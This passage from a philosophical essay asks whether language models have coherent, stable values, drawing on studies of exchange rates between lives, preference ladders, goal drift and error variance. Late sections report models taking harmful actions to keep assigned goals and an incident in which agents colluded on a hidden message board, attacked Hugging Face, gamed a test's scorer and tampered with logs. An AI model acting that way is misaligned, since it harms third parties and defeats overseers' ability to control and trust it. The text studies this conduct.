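The gap between the countries is therefore about 2.3a, the amount the curve rises when the number of American lives goes from 1 to 10, or from 100 to 1,000. If a model hardly responds to the number of lives, a is small, and even a slight preference between countries produces a huge exchange rate.

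The same would happen with the flat donor. Her offers of $100 and $104 fit a logarithmic curve that rises by $1.33 for each tenfold increase in wells. If she offered $101.33 for 10 wells in a country she liked slightly better, her exchange rate between the two countries would be 10 to 1, even though her offers for them would differ by only 1.3 percent.

The exchange rates are good evidence of disproportion, but they don't show how much of it is bias and how much is neglect of numbers. The shape of the curve suggests at least some neglect, because going from 1,000 lives to 2,000 adds no more utility than going from 1 to 2. Many people's donations follow a similar pattern. The utilities are inferred from how reliably a model chooses, which may not match how much more it values one thing than another. Mazeika and colleagues checked this with gambles over other outcomes. They found that in more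 capable models, a gamble's fitted utility was closer to the average utility of its possible results.

GPT-4o's choices may also be out of proportion by its own standard. Mazeika and colleagues remark that it may answer no when asked directly whether it prefers one country's people to another's. If so, its choices conflict with its answer, as the donor's gifts conflict with her remark about relief.

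Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had created the inequality. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed that option, GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others. They averaged its ratings instead of fitting curves, so they reproduced the unequal treatment of countries but not the exchange rates.

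GPT-4o may value lives equally and settle forced choices by some trivial association, as a person does when told to pick a number. Or it may value them unequally and avoid showing this when it can give a more respectable answer. A better test would offer "No preference" in a choice between 1 Japanese life and 5 American lives. GPT-4o should choose the 5 if it values lives equally, and the 1 if it values 1 Japanese life as much as 10 American ones. If it still chose "No preference", it would be ignoring the numbers.

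### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set models a harder test. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turn each one into a seven-step ladder. Steps 1 to 3 were worse versions of the original outcome, step 4 was the original, and steps 5 to 7 were better versions. A ladder about a well, for instance, might run from muddy water for a few weeks a year to clean water all year round. Human reviewers picked out 35 ladders that needed revision.

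GPT-5.5, a model made by OpenAI, then audited 146 ladders in three ways:

- It chose between every two steps of a ladder, in both orders. A ladder survived if GPT-5.5 picked the intended step at least 95 percent of the time.
- It judged ten times whether each move up the ladder changed only the intended property. A ladder failed if there was strong evidence against at least four of its six moves.
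- It sorted the seven steps after Ajayi and colleagues had shuffled them. A ladder survived only if GPT-5.5 recovered the intended order exactly.

One hundred ladders passed all three checks. Each model then compared every step of these ladders with 30 fixed statements, answering each question 20 times, 10 in each order. This came to 4,200 answers per ladder and about 420,000 per model.

For each ladder and comparison statement, Ajayi and colleagues drew a curve showing how often the model chose each of the seven steps over the statement. A curve passes if it never falls. Suppose a model chooses the steps 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 times out of 20:

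0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90

This curve passes. If the model chose step 5 only 9 times, the curve would be:

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75, 0.90

This curve fails, because step 5 does worse than step 4 against the same statement.

A bigger fall would mean that the preferences are circular, like the donor's. If she were offered different numbers of wells against the library, her curve would fall from 1 at 10 wells to 0 at 20, because she would always choose 10 wells over the library but never 20.

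Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. On average, 59.5 percent of curves passed. Scores ranged from 10.1 percent for the GLM-4.5 base model, which has not been trained to be an assistant, to 80.1 percent for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Without the base model, the average is 62.8 percent.

These scores are well above chance. A model that picked a winner at random for each step and stuck to it in all 20 trials would pass only about 6 percent of the time, because only 8 of the 128 possible patterns of wins and losses pass. The failures are still surprising, because the models chose the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97 percent of the time. When they compared the steps with something else, their choices did not always follow the same order.

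For the best models, this result may conflict less than it seems to with the other paper's finding that circles occur less than 1 percent of the time in the largest models. A curve can contain a circle in 21 ways, since any two of its seven steps can form one with the comparison statement. If each of the 21 were circular 1 percent of the time, independently of the rest, 19 percent of curves would fail, which is close to the 20 percent that Opus 4.6 failed. This comparison is rough, because the 21 are not independent and a curve can fail without containing a full circle. It also doesn't explain GPT-5.4, which failed 41 percent of its curves with reasoning and 59 percent without.

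### Whether small dips are noise

A single answer out of 140 can make a curve fail, so chance could explain some of the failures. If a model's real tendencies matched the passing curve above, and its 20 answers at each step varied randomly around them, its curve would fail more than half the time.

The models' answers probably varied much less than this. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero, and they report that the models mostly chose one option nearly every time. A typical dip therefore probably means that a model changed its answer outright.

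However, at a temperature of zero, a model that leans 51 to 49 towards an option will choose it every time. Its slight preference will look decisive, even though a small change of wording could reverse its answers. To find out how strong the reversed preferences are, researchers would have to repeat the test at a higher temperature, as Mazeika and colleagues did in most of their experiments. Ajayi and colleagues define a measure of which dips are statistically significant but report no results for it. Some of the failures may therefore be trivial, but it is not yet known how many.

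### Whether incomplete preferences excuse reversals

Ajayi and colleagues support their assumption about improved options by citing "Take the Sugar", a 2010 paper by the philosopher Caspar Hare. Hare discusses people who have no preference between two very different things and still have none when one gets slightly better. In such a case, a reversal may not be a mistake.

If a model doesn't rank some options against each other, forcing it to choose between them can make its preferences look circular. The same can happen with a person who tosses a coin between options she can't rank. But a utility function can't represent preferences that leave options unranked, so this explanation doesn't help defend the claim that models have complete rankings.

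Mazeika and colleagues may have found a gap in GPT-4o's preferences, though they interpreted it as indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Utilities also fitted many models' choices much better when they counted "always A" as an even split. But if GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. If it still answered "A" whichever option came first at both $2,900 and $3,100, its preferences would be incomplete.

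Gaps of this sort do not by themselves make a curve fail. In the ladder test, each option comes first half the time, so "always A" counts as 0.5. If a model answered "always A" whenever it had no preference, the low steps would lose to the comparison statement, the middle steps would tie with it and the high steps would beat it, so the curve would pass. A gap leads to a reversal only if the model fills it erratically, perhaps because of some detail in the wording. Even then, a gap can't excuse a reversal at step 5 if the model really prefers step 4 to the comparison statement, because it prefers step 5 to step 4 and so should prefer step 5 to the statement as well.

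Researchers could find out how many reversals are due to indifference by adding "No preference" to the answers, as Khan and colleagues did. Those reversals should then disappear.

### Models that ignore the steps

Ties count as passing, so a curve that is flat at 0.5 or 1 passes. A model whose choices didn't depend on the steps could therefore score 100 percent.

A flat curve can be correct. If the comparison statement describes a cure for cancer and the steps of the ladder describe kayaks of different quality, a model should prefer the cure at every step. But passing with a flat curve doesn't show that the model gives each step the right weight.

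This matters most for the top scorer, Opus 4.6, whose average curves Ajayi and colleagues describe as notably flat. They also checked whether each curve rose by more than chance would explain. On average 77.2 percent of curves did, but for Opus 4.6 with reasoning only 58.0 percent did, the lowest share of any configuration. Since 80.1 percent of its curves passed, at least 22 percent passed without a clear rise. GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning had a clear rise in 86.1 percent of its curves, but only 25.3 percent passed.

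The flat donor would get a perfect score here, as she would for goal-directedness, because 10,000 wells would do at least as well as 10 whichever statement they were compared with.

Ajayi and colleagues also dropped outcomes that differ only in quantity, such as receiving $10 or $10 million, although disproportion is easiest to see in these. They told Opus 4.6 to vary the quality or magnitude of a property instead of the number of items. The test is therefore much better at detecting inconsistency than disproportion. To detect disproportion, researchers would need gambles or comparison statements that cover a known range in small steps, and evidence of what the model treats as important.

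### Reasoning, scale and topic

A model with reasoning on writes out its thinking before it answers. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with reasoning on and with it off. The table gives the percentage of curves that passed and the percentage that clearly rose.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Clear rise, reasoning off | Clear rise, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
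| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Reasoning raised the pass rate of five of the six models, with large gains for the GPT-5.4 models, but lowered that of GLM-4.5-Hybrid by 8.8 points. It also lowered the share of curves with a clear rise in all six models, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves. Flatter curves could be sensible if a model that thinks for longer decides that a change in world poverty outweighs a kayak of any quality. But the higher pass rates alone don't show that reasoning makes a model put close options in a better order.

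Larger models did not reliably score better. GPT-5.4-Mini scored better than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3B, scored about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, might make the small model's values more coherent, but three sizes of one model are too few to show this.

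*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found that coherence rises with capability. The researchers had 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose which of two questions to answer and then answer it. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. But several of the weaker models tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. When the researchers excluded the models that did this most, the correlation weakened to −0.60. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, it weakened to −0.25, which is not statistically significant.

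Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because they count circular preferences regardless of the cause. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's habit of always answering "A" as a way of expressing indifference, and average it out. Some of the apparent growth in coherence therefore depends on whether always answering "A" counts as a bad answer or as no preference.

With reasoning on, models passed 89 percent of the curves about life and species, but only 43 percent of those about religion and 39 percent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreement about religion and freedom in the text they learn from. This is plausible, but the results by topic are limited evidence because they come from so few ladders. There were four for life and species, three for personal freedom and one for religion, so awkward wording in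 that one ladder could account for the whole result on religion.

### Ladders written and audited by models

Opus 4.6 got the highest score, but it also wrote the ladders, and a model may be more consistent about sentences it would itself have written. Any such advantage can't be very large, because GLM-4.5-Hybrid had no part in the process and scored 79.5 percent without reasoning. The GPT-5.4 models, which are closely related to the auditor, mostly scored lower than that.

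The audit affected the 97 percent figure. Ajayi and colleagues kept only the ladders that GPT-5.5 put in the intended order, so it is unsurprising that similar models agreed with that order. Human auditors might have kept different ladders.

The check that each move changed only one property was also lenient. Only 9 of the 146 ladders passed outright, and another 115 stayed in with inconclusive results. So an "improved" step may sometimes have added something a model had reason to dislike.

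The charge of inconsistency doesn't depend on whether the ladders are right about what is better. If a model itself prefers step 5 to step 4, step 4 to the comparison statement, and the statement to step 5, its choices are circular even if the auditor ranked the steps badly. But Ajayi and colleagues report that models ordered a ladder without mistakes in just 817 of 1,500 cases. A fairer score would count only those cases.

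### Changes of wording and format

Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, changed their punctuation and wording, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the model's utilities stayed highly correlated across the different versions of the questions.

Khan and colleagues found much less stability. They asked five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. The models' answers often shifted by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. In another experiment, models rated cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Some of the ratings changed when the models had to give reasons, or when they played a career coach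 instead of a hiring manager.

When a model ranks hundreds of very different outcomes, its rankings under different wordings will correlate strongly as long as disasters stay near the bottom and very good outcomes near the top, even if outcomes ranked close together switch places with every rewording. Models also reverse their preferences between neighboring steps in a graded series of options. The evidence suggests that their broad preferences are fairly robust, but that many of their finer ones depend on how the question is worded.

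Language models also price things inconsistently. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that none of six models, asked to value things in dollars through several kinds of question, gave answers that all fitted one utility function. Changing the kind of question sometimes reversed which of two offers ranked higher, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's students showed a similar reversal with their bets. Some of the models' inconsistency could come from the test's assumption that an extra dollar always has the same value.

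A model may also say that it prefers an outcome and do nothing to get it. Zhou and Ackerman tried using models' preferences as incentives for better work, but found no reliable effect. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by making models do the tasks they chose. Nearly all the models preferred abstract, reflective questions to ordinary ones that people had posted online, and all 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. They also chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors.

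### What each of the four views should conclude

Interpretationists who follow Dennett should accept that these models have some broad preferences, because fitted utilities predict their choices well. Where a model reverses its choice between neighbouring steps, they should call its values indeterminate. Davidson would require more, since he denied that a typed conversation could show that a computer meant anything.

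Korsgaard can't settle the matter from these records, because a model that meets each question in a new conversation never has to consider whether one answer bears on another. Researchers could show the model a case where it reversed its choice and ask it to explain. An apology would prove little, since developers train models to please the people who rate them. If the model then treated similar new cases consistently, that would be some evidence that it has a principle.

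Philosophers closer to Hume don't object to strange exchange rates in themselves. A model that always valued 1 Japanese life above 9 American ones could have a consistent ranking, even if an appalling one. They should object to circular preferences. Still, Street's test doesn't disqualify a model with circular preferences, any more than it disqualified Tversky's students, because in a fresh conversation the model doesn't have its other answers in mind. So on her view, circular preferences show that a model's valuations conflict, but leave open whether it has any values.

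On the lenient view, having values requires a state that affects what the model does. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple formulas, called probes, to read the utility of an outcome from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. These models therefore represent how good an outcome is, though the representation might reflect what people in general think rather than what the model itself values. On this view, the best candidates for a model's values are the kinds of work it keeps choosing and then does. GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives is a much weaker candidate, because its preference between countries disappeared when it could decline to choose.

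## Whether coherent choices show stable goals

A utility function fitted to a system's choices describes how the system chose during testing. It doesn't show whether the system would choose the same way next week or after a new prompt. The shifting donor, for example, had perfectly consistent valuations in January but valued the library differently by February.

Language models can change much faster than she did. Suppose a developer instructs a model to play the persona of Silas, a miser who ranks everything by the money it saves. Silas might choose between hundreds of outcomes without his preferences ever forming a circle, and a utility function fitted to half of his choices might perfectly predict the other half. But once the developer deletes the instruction, the same model may rank the outcomes by kindness.

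Inconsistent preferences can also coexist with a persistent goal. A mathematician may prefer restaurant A to B, B to C, and C to A, and still spend thirty years on one theorem. An AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools) might contradict itself when comparing kayaks and libraries, but spend all night trying to book a train ticket, switching websites whenever one fails. Its inconsistency would interfere with that goal only if it affected the choices that lead to the ticket.

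### The model, the persona and the conversation

Whether a goal lasts depends partly on what has the goal. The goal could belong to the trained model, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same from one conversation to the next. It could also belong to a persona such as Silas, who may appear in many conversations, or to a single conversation, which may end within minutes.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023) that people should think of a chatbot as playing a part. They illustrate this with a guessing game in which the chatbot has to think of an object and answer questions about it. A person would pick an object at the start and stick to it. When the other player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier answers, but if it generates that last reply again, it may name a different object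 that fits just as well, so it apparently never settled on one. They think a model likewise keeps many possible characters open, and each turn of the conversation rules some out. On this account, Silas wants money much as Hamlet wants revenge, and we don't have to suppose that the model wants it too. But a character can still do real damage, because anyone Silas tricks into sending him money has really lost it.

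Interpretationists can ascribe goals to any of the three candidates, as long as doing so explains enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that a system can have beliefs and desires on this view without being conscious or even intelligent. They compare this with the idea that language models are like libraries, which pass on what people have written and have no desires of their own. That idea has trouble explaining new names. If a model writes a poem and then invents a name for it, the name can't get its reference from human texts, because none of them used it for that poem. It is easier to suppose that the model intended to name the poem. But the intention would seem to belong to one conversation, since the poem doesn't exist in any other.

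Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accept that language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have settled dispositions to act. Coding agents divide a job into parts, run tests and revise plans that fail, and it is natural to explain this by what they believe and want. But their goals come from users, they start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and a slight change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

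They suggest two replies. The first is that every session produces a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poetry another was writing yesterday. This explains the variety, but an agent that exists for an afternoon can't have goals that outlast it. The second is that a single hidden goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the outputs, and that the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe. That would give the trained model a lasting goal. But if every output counts as an attempt to please, this explanation could fit any behavior, as Shah's utility function did. To test it, a researcher would have to find cases in which pleasing the user and, say, telling the truth call for different answers, and predict which answer the model will give.

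Developers can also store goals outside the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss language agents, which combine a language model with files that record in ordinary sentences what the agent has seen, plans and wants. One agent in a simulated town had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program fed this goal and the agent's important memories into the model. The agent then invited every resident, asked what they would like to do, and worked their suggestions into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent has desires according to almost all the theories they consider. Its goal lasted because it was stored in a file, much as Bratman's policies carry a decision from one day to the next. If someone had changed "party" to "funeral" in the file, the agent would presumably have planned a funeral just as diligently, without any change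 to the model.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies Lewis's question about Karl to AI systems. Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour, but researchers studying an AI system can also start from facts about its computations. Finding which concepts are active inside the system doesn't show what thought it is representing. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the thought may be "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete thought about an earthquake could be a belief that one has happened or a goal of causing one. Chalmers would like researchers to log a system's main attitudes over time.

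Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at the moment, from dispositional ones. A network's activations would encode the former and its weights the latter. This distinction only partly separates Silas's goals from the model's, because the weights also encode the model's readiness to become Silas when prompted to. Finding a goal in the weights would therefore not show that it operates in every conversation. A log covering many different prompts could show which goals recur.

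### Holding a goal through a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well models keep to a goal during one long conversation. Four models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each managed a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions set a goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The model then received news stories and emails from staff and investors that favoured the other goal but never included an order to switch.

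Arike and colleagues scored drift as the share of its budget that a model put into the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it put there under pressure. A model that invested 80 percent correctly without pressure and 60 percent with it would score 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. When the instructions added that this was the model's only goal and that it should ignore the other goal, drift nearly disappeared.

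Some of the drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of vague instructions. A human manager who kept getting letters from investors about emissions might well conclude that they wanted more than profit. She would have changed her beliefs about her job without changing her values.

In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit until the fund met a target, then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading for profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's investments never scored above zero for drift in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell its old stocks. The other models were also worse at selling stocks they should no longer hold than at buying the right ones.

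Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the trading phase with one long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift went away, so length alone did not explain it. When they replaced the models' own replies with random nonsense, the models drifted more as the nonsense accumulated. This suggests that models copy their earlier behaviour patterns, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, a model can appear to have a stable goal just because it repeats itself, and the same repetition will make it fail when its goal requires new behaviour.

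Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the test on newer models, most of them from 2025. All showed practically no drift under pressure over 30 rounds except GPT-4o mini, which was included for comparison. The newer models then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already managed contrary to the assigned goal, and they could see its transcript. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. In the hardest version, which included a temporary goal lasting 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten rounds. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept stocks they should have sold.

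Another of their experiments bears on whether a goal belongs to the model itself or depends on the conversation. After a model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, Menon and colleagues rewrote its original instructions to tell it to minimise emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on did so in most runs. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, even though the instruction to do so was gone. The transcript probably explains why they did, because a fresh conversation with the new instructions would presumably have produced a low-emission fund from the start.

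In all these tests, the goals came from the prompt. A model that drifts from a prompted goal may be unstable, or it may be returning to a goal it learned in training. Arike and colleagues did not study goals learned in training, which matter more to anyone worried about what a model will do in situations its instructions don't cover.

### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models go wrong by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divided a model's error on repeated attempts at a task into two parts:

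Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. One that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. Error-incoherence is closer to instability than to inconsistency, because it compares a model's answers to the same question on different attempts.

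The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. This held even among attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones. As the Qwen3 models grew, the random share fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently on nearly every attempt.

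Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future systems will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their measurements support this less firmly than it might seem, because they measure the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a larger model cuts its squared bias from 8 to 1 and its variance from 2 to 1. Variance's share of the error rises from 20 to 50 percent, even though the larger model is less erratic.

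An agent with a fixed aim can also make errors that are mostly variance. In the coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which of a program's tests each attempt passed. A saboteur who made exactly one of ten tests fail on every attempt, picking it at random, would fail each test a tenth of the time. Each test's squared bias would be 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so 90% of his error would count as random even though his aim never changed. There is no sign that the models did this, but the measure could not have detected it.

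### One conflict put in several ways

A model's priorities may also change with the form of the question. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 252 conflicts in which it had to do something harmful or lose a goal. The conflicts combined 14 goals with 18 harms, which ranged from routine disruptions to a hundred deaths.

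First they had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and fitted a scale of importance to one set and a scale of severity to the other. These scales agreed with the direction of 99 percent of the comparisons between goals and 98 percent of those between harms. They then measured how strongly the model leaned towards harm in each conflict, from the probabilities it gave to its two possible answers. A simple formula predicted this fairly well:

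Lean towards harm ≈ a + b × importance of goal − c × severity of harm

When a, b and c were fitted to some of the conflicts, the formula explained 56 percent of the variation in the other conflicts. So in this format the model's priorities were orderly, and it traded the goal off against the harm.

Jaipersaud and Creager then put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios and varied only how the model had to respond. When it chose between two labels, it favoured harm with an average probability of 37.5 percent. It chose harm 47.8 percent of the time when it described its next action in a sentence, and 73.8 percent of the time when it had to issue a command to a software tool. Putting the conflicts into scenarios had itself made harm less likely than in the bare questions, but the order of the conflicts stayed largely the same (rank correlation 0.69). The model's ranking of the conflicts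 was therefore more stable than its threshold for choosing harm.

The researchers also turned the conflicts into tasks in a simulated mailbox. The model acted harmfully in 45.3 percent of runs when the prompt stated the conflict, in 25.4 percent when it had to work out which action would save its goal, and in only 2.8 percent when it also had to find the relevant messages. The last figure is low partly because 84 percent of those runs ended with the model neither doing the harm nor declining to. Refusals also contributed, since only about one in six of the remaining runs ended in harm. These figures are rough because a language model classified the runs, and its label matched a human's in only 25 of the 30 that the researchers checked.

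Answers did carry over to action almost perfectly when Jaipersaud and Creager wrote them into the transcript before asking the model to act. The model did the harm about 98 percent of the time after a harmful answer and about 3 percent of the time after a refusal. Since it hadn't produced either answer itself, it was following whichever choice was recorded as its own in the transcript, which doesn't show commitment. The fund managers had done the same when they took over from GPT-4o mini.

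### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, when many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate on an unapproved message board. They posted over 70,000 messages there, and 700 of the agents joined the attack.

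According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked, and to have been less interested in stealing answers. The scorer was the program that decided whether an attempt had succeeded.

The order of events supports this reading. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days on coordinated research into how to make the scorer accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Agents that needed only answers would have had little left to do once they had the cheat. The single aim of getting past the scorer explains why they went on and why so many different activities fitted together.

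The agents' messages are another source of evidence, and in one respect a better one than a questionnaire, because the agents wrote them to get things done. But noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts examined were spoofed, so an investigator can't assume that the agents' accounts of themselves are accurate.

A reader commenting on a Planned Obsolescence post, in which one of the investigators discussed the case, offered a simpler explanation, that perhaps the system was just trying very hard to complete its task and found that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator all helped. This is compatible with METR's reading, since an agent that wants to pass a test has a reason to study whatever grades it. The two explanations differ over whether the agents would have lost interest in the scorer if researchers had guaranteed them a pass. If so, they wanted to understand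 it only as a means of passing. If not, understanding or beating it had become an aim in itself.

Either way, the attribution covers one week and one kind of task. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, so the plan seems to have lasted for days partly because the board preserved it, as the party planner's file preserved her goal. Hundreds of agents did not take part, including one that worked out what another was doing, called it malicious and stayed out. It would be rash to conclude that the underlying model has the goal of defeating scorers wherever it runs. But the investigators could identify what the attackers were trying to do without fitting a utility function to them or checking whether their preferences among three charities were circular.

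### Whether exploitation makes agents coherent

Some theorists, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, expect these gaps to close as systems become more capable. They argue that an agent with incoherent preferences will throw away things it wants, so a sufficiently capable agent will have coherent ones. The usual illustration is the donor's circle, which cost her $3 and left her where she started. But the argument is supposed to cover incomplete preferences as well.

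Suppose the donor holds a pledge for 10 wells and $100 worth of spare parts. She can't rank the wells against a library, and the spare parts make no difference to that, though she naturally prefers having them to not having them. A broker offers her the library in exchange for her pledge. She has no preference against the swap and accepts. He then offers 10 wells, without the parts, in exchange for the library. Again she has no preference against it, and again she accepts. She now has the same 10 wells and has lost $100 worth of parts:

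10 wells + $100 of parts → library → 10 wells

Elliott Thornley replied in "There Are No Coherence Theorems" (2023) that none of the theorems people cite shows that such an agent must lose out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, covers agents whose preferences meet its conditions, and does not show that all other agents can be exploited. The donor's preferences allow both swaps but do not require them, and she can protect herself by never choosing anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the wells with the parts, she refuses the wells without them and keeps the library. She never has to act against a preference, and she still can't rank wells against libraries.

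One objection to the donor's rule is that it depends on her past choices. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), defends the principle that a rational choice depends only on what lies ahead. The donor violates this principle, because she would trade the library for plain wells if she had always owned it. Thornley can answer that he is asking whether she loses anything, and she doesn't. But following his rule requires remembering earlier offers, and a language model that gets each offer in a new conversation doesn't know what it turned down in the last one.

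John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different reply in "Why Not Subagents?" (2023). They compare an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members each have a veto, and argue that the members would do better by striking a deal. Suppose one part of the donor cares only about wells and another only about library shelves. Tomorrow a coin toss will decide whether she can gain 20 wells at the cost of one shelf, or 20 shelves at the cost of one well. If each part uses its veto, she turns down both offers. If they agree today to accept whichever comes, the part that cares about wells can expect:

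0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 1 = 9.5 extra wells

The other part can expect 9.5 extra shelves. By making the deal, the donor in effect adopts an exchange rate between wells and shelves, which makes her preferences more complete. This gives an agent a good reason to fill in its preferences, but only where it can foresee the offers and bind itself in advance.

Exploitation probably creates some pressure towards coherence, as Grace argued, but only where someone offers the relevant trades and the agent loses something by accepting them. Developers who train a model to write software will penalise it for undoing its own work. They have much less reason to penalise circular answers about kayaks and libraries, and the model can go on giving them without losing anything.

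Hägele and colleagues also report a survey that counts against the prediction. One group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. However, the second group may have been judging how simple a creature's life is. An insect that does only a few things can easily seem more coherent than a statesman who does thousands, even if the statesman is better at making his actions serve one goal.

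Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would not show that an agent's goals are stable. A broker can exploit a change of mind only if he sees it coming, as he could with Parfit's man, who pays $2 a week because his attitude to pain changes every Tuesday. An agent with a perfect ranking today may have a different perfect ranking tomorrow, and no one can profit from the switch if no one foresaw it. Bostrom holds that an agent with goals for the future has an interest in protecting them from change. That would connect coherence with stability, but only in an agent able to protect itself. Silas lacks that ability, because he can't stop the developer from deleting his prompt, however much he may care about next year's savings.

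### What an evaluator may infer

If a system's choices are coherent, an evaluator can use them to predict its other choices in similar conditions. To learn whether its goals are stable, she has to change the conditions and see which preferences persist. She might ask the same questions under several personas, in the middle of a long task, after another agent's mistakes, and with tools that let the system act. A preference that appears under only one persona belongs to that persona, but if it recurs under unrelated prompts, it more likely belongs to the trained model. A high score for goal-directedness needs the same test, since it also describes the system only in the situations where it was measured.

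If a system's choices are incoherent, no single ranking fits all the answers a researcher collected. The system may have conflicting preferences or no preferences about those options, or the question format may have produced the conflict. The researcher can partly distinguish these explanations by allowing "no preference" as an answer and by repeating the questions in one sitting. Incoherent choices don't show that the system has no goals, because the options in the questions may have little to do with what it pursues when it is working on a task.

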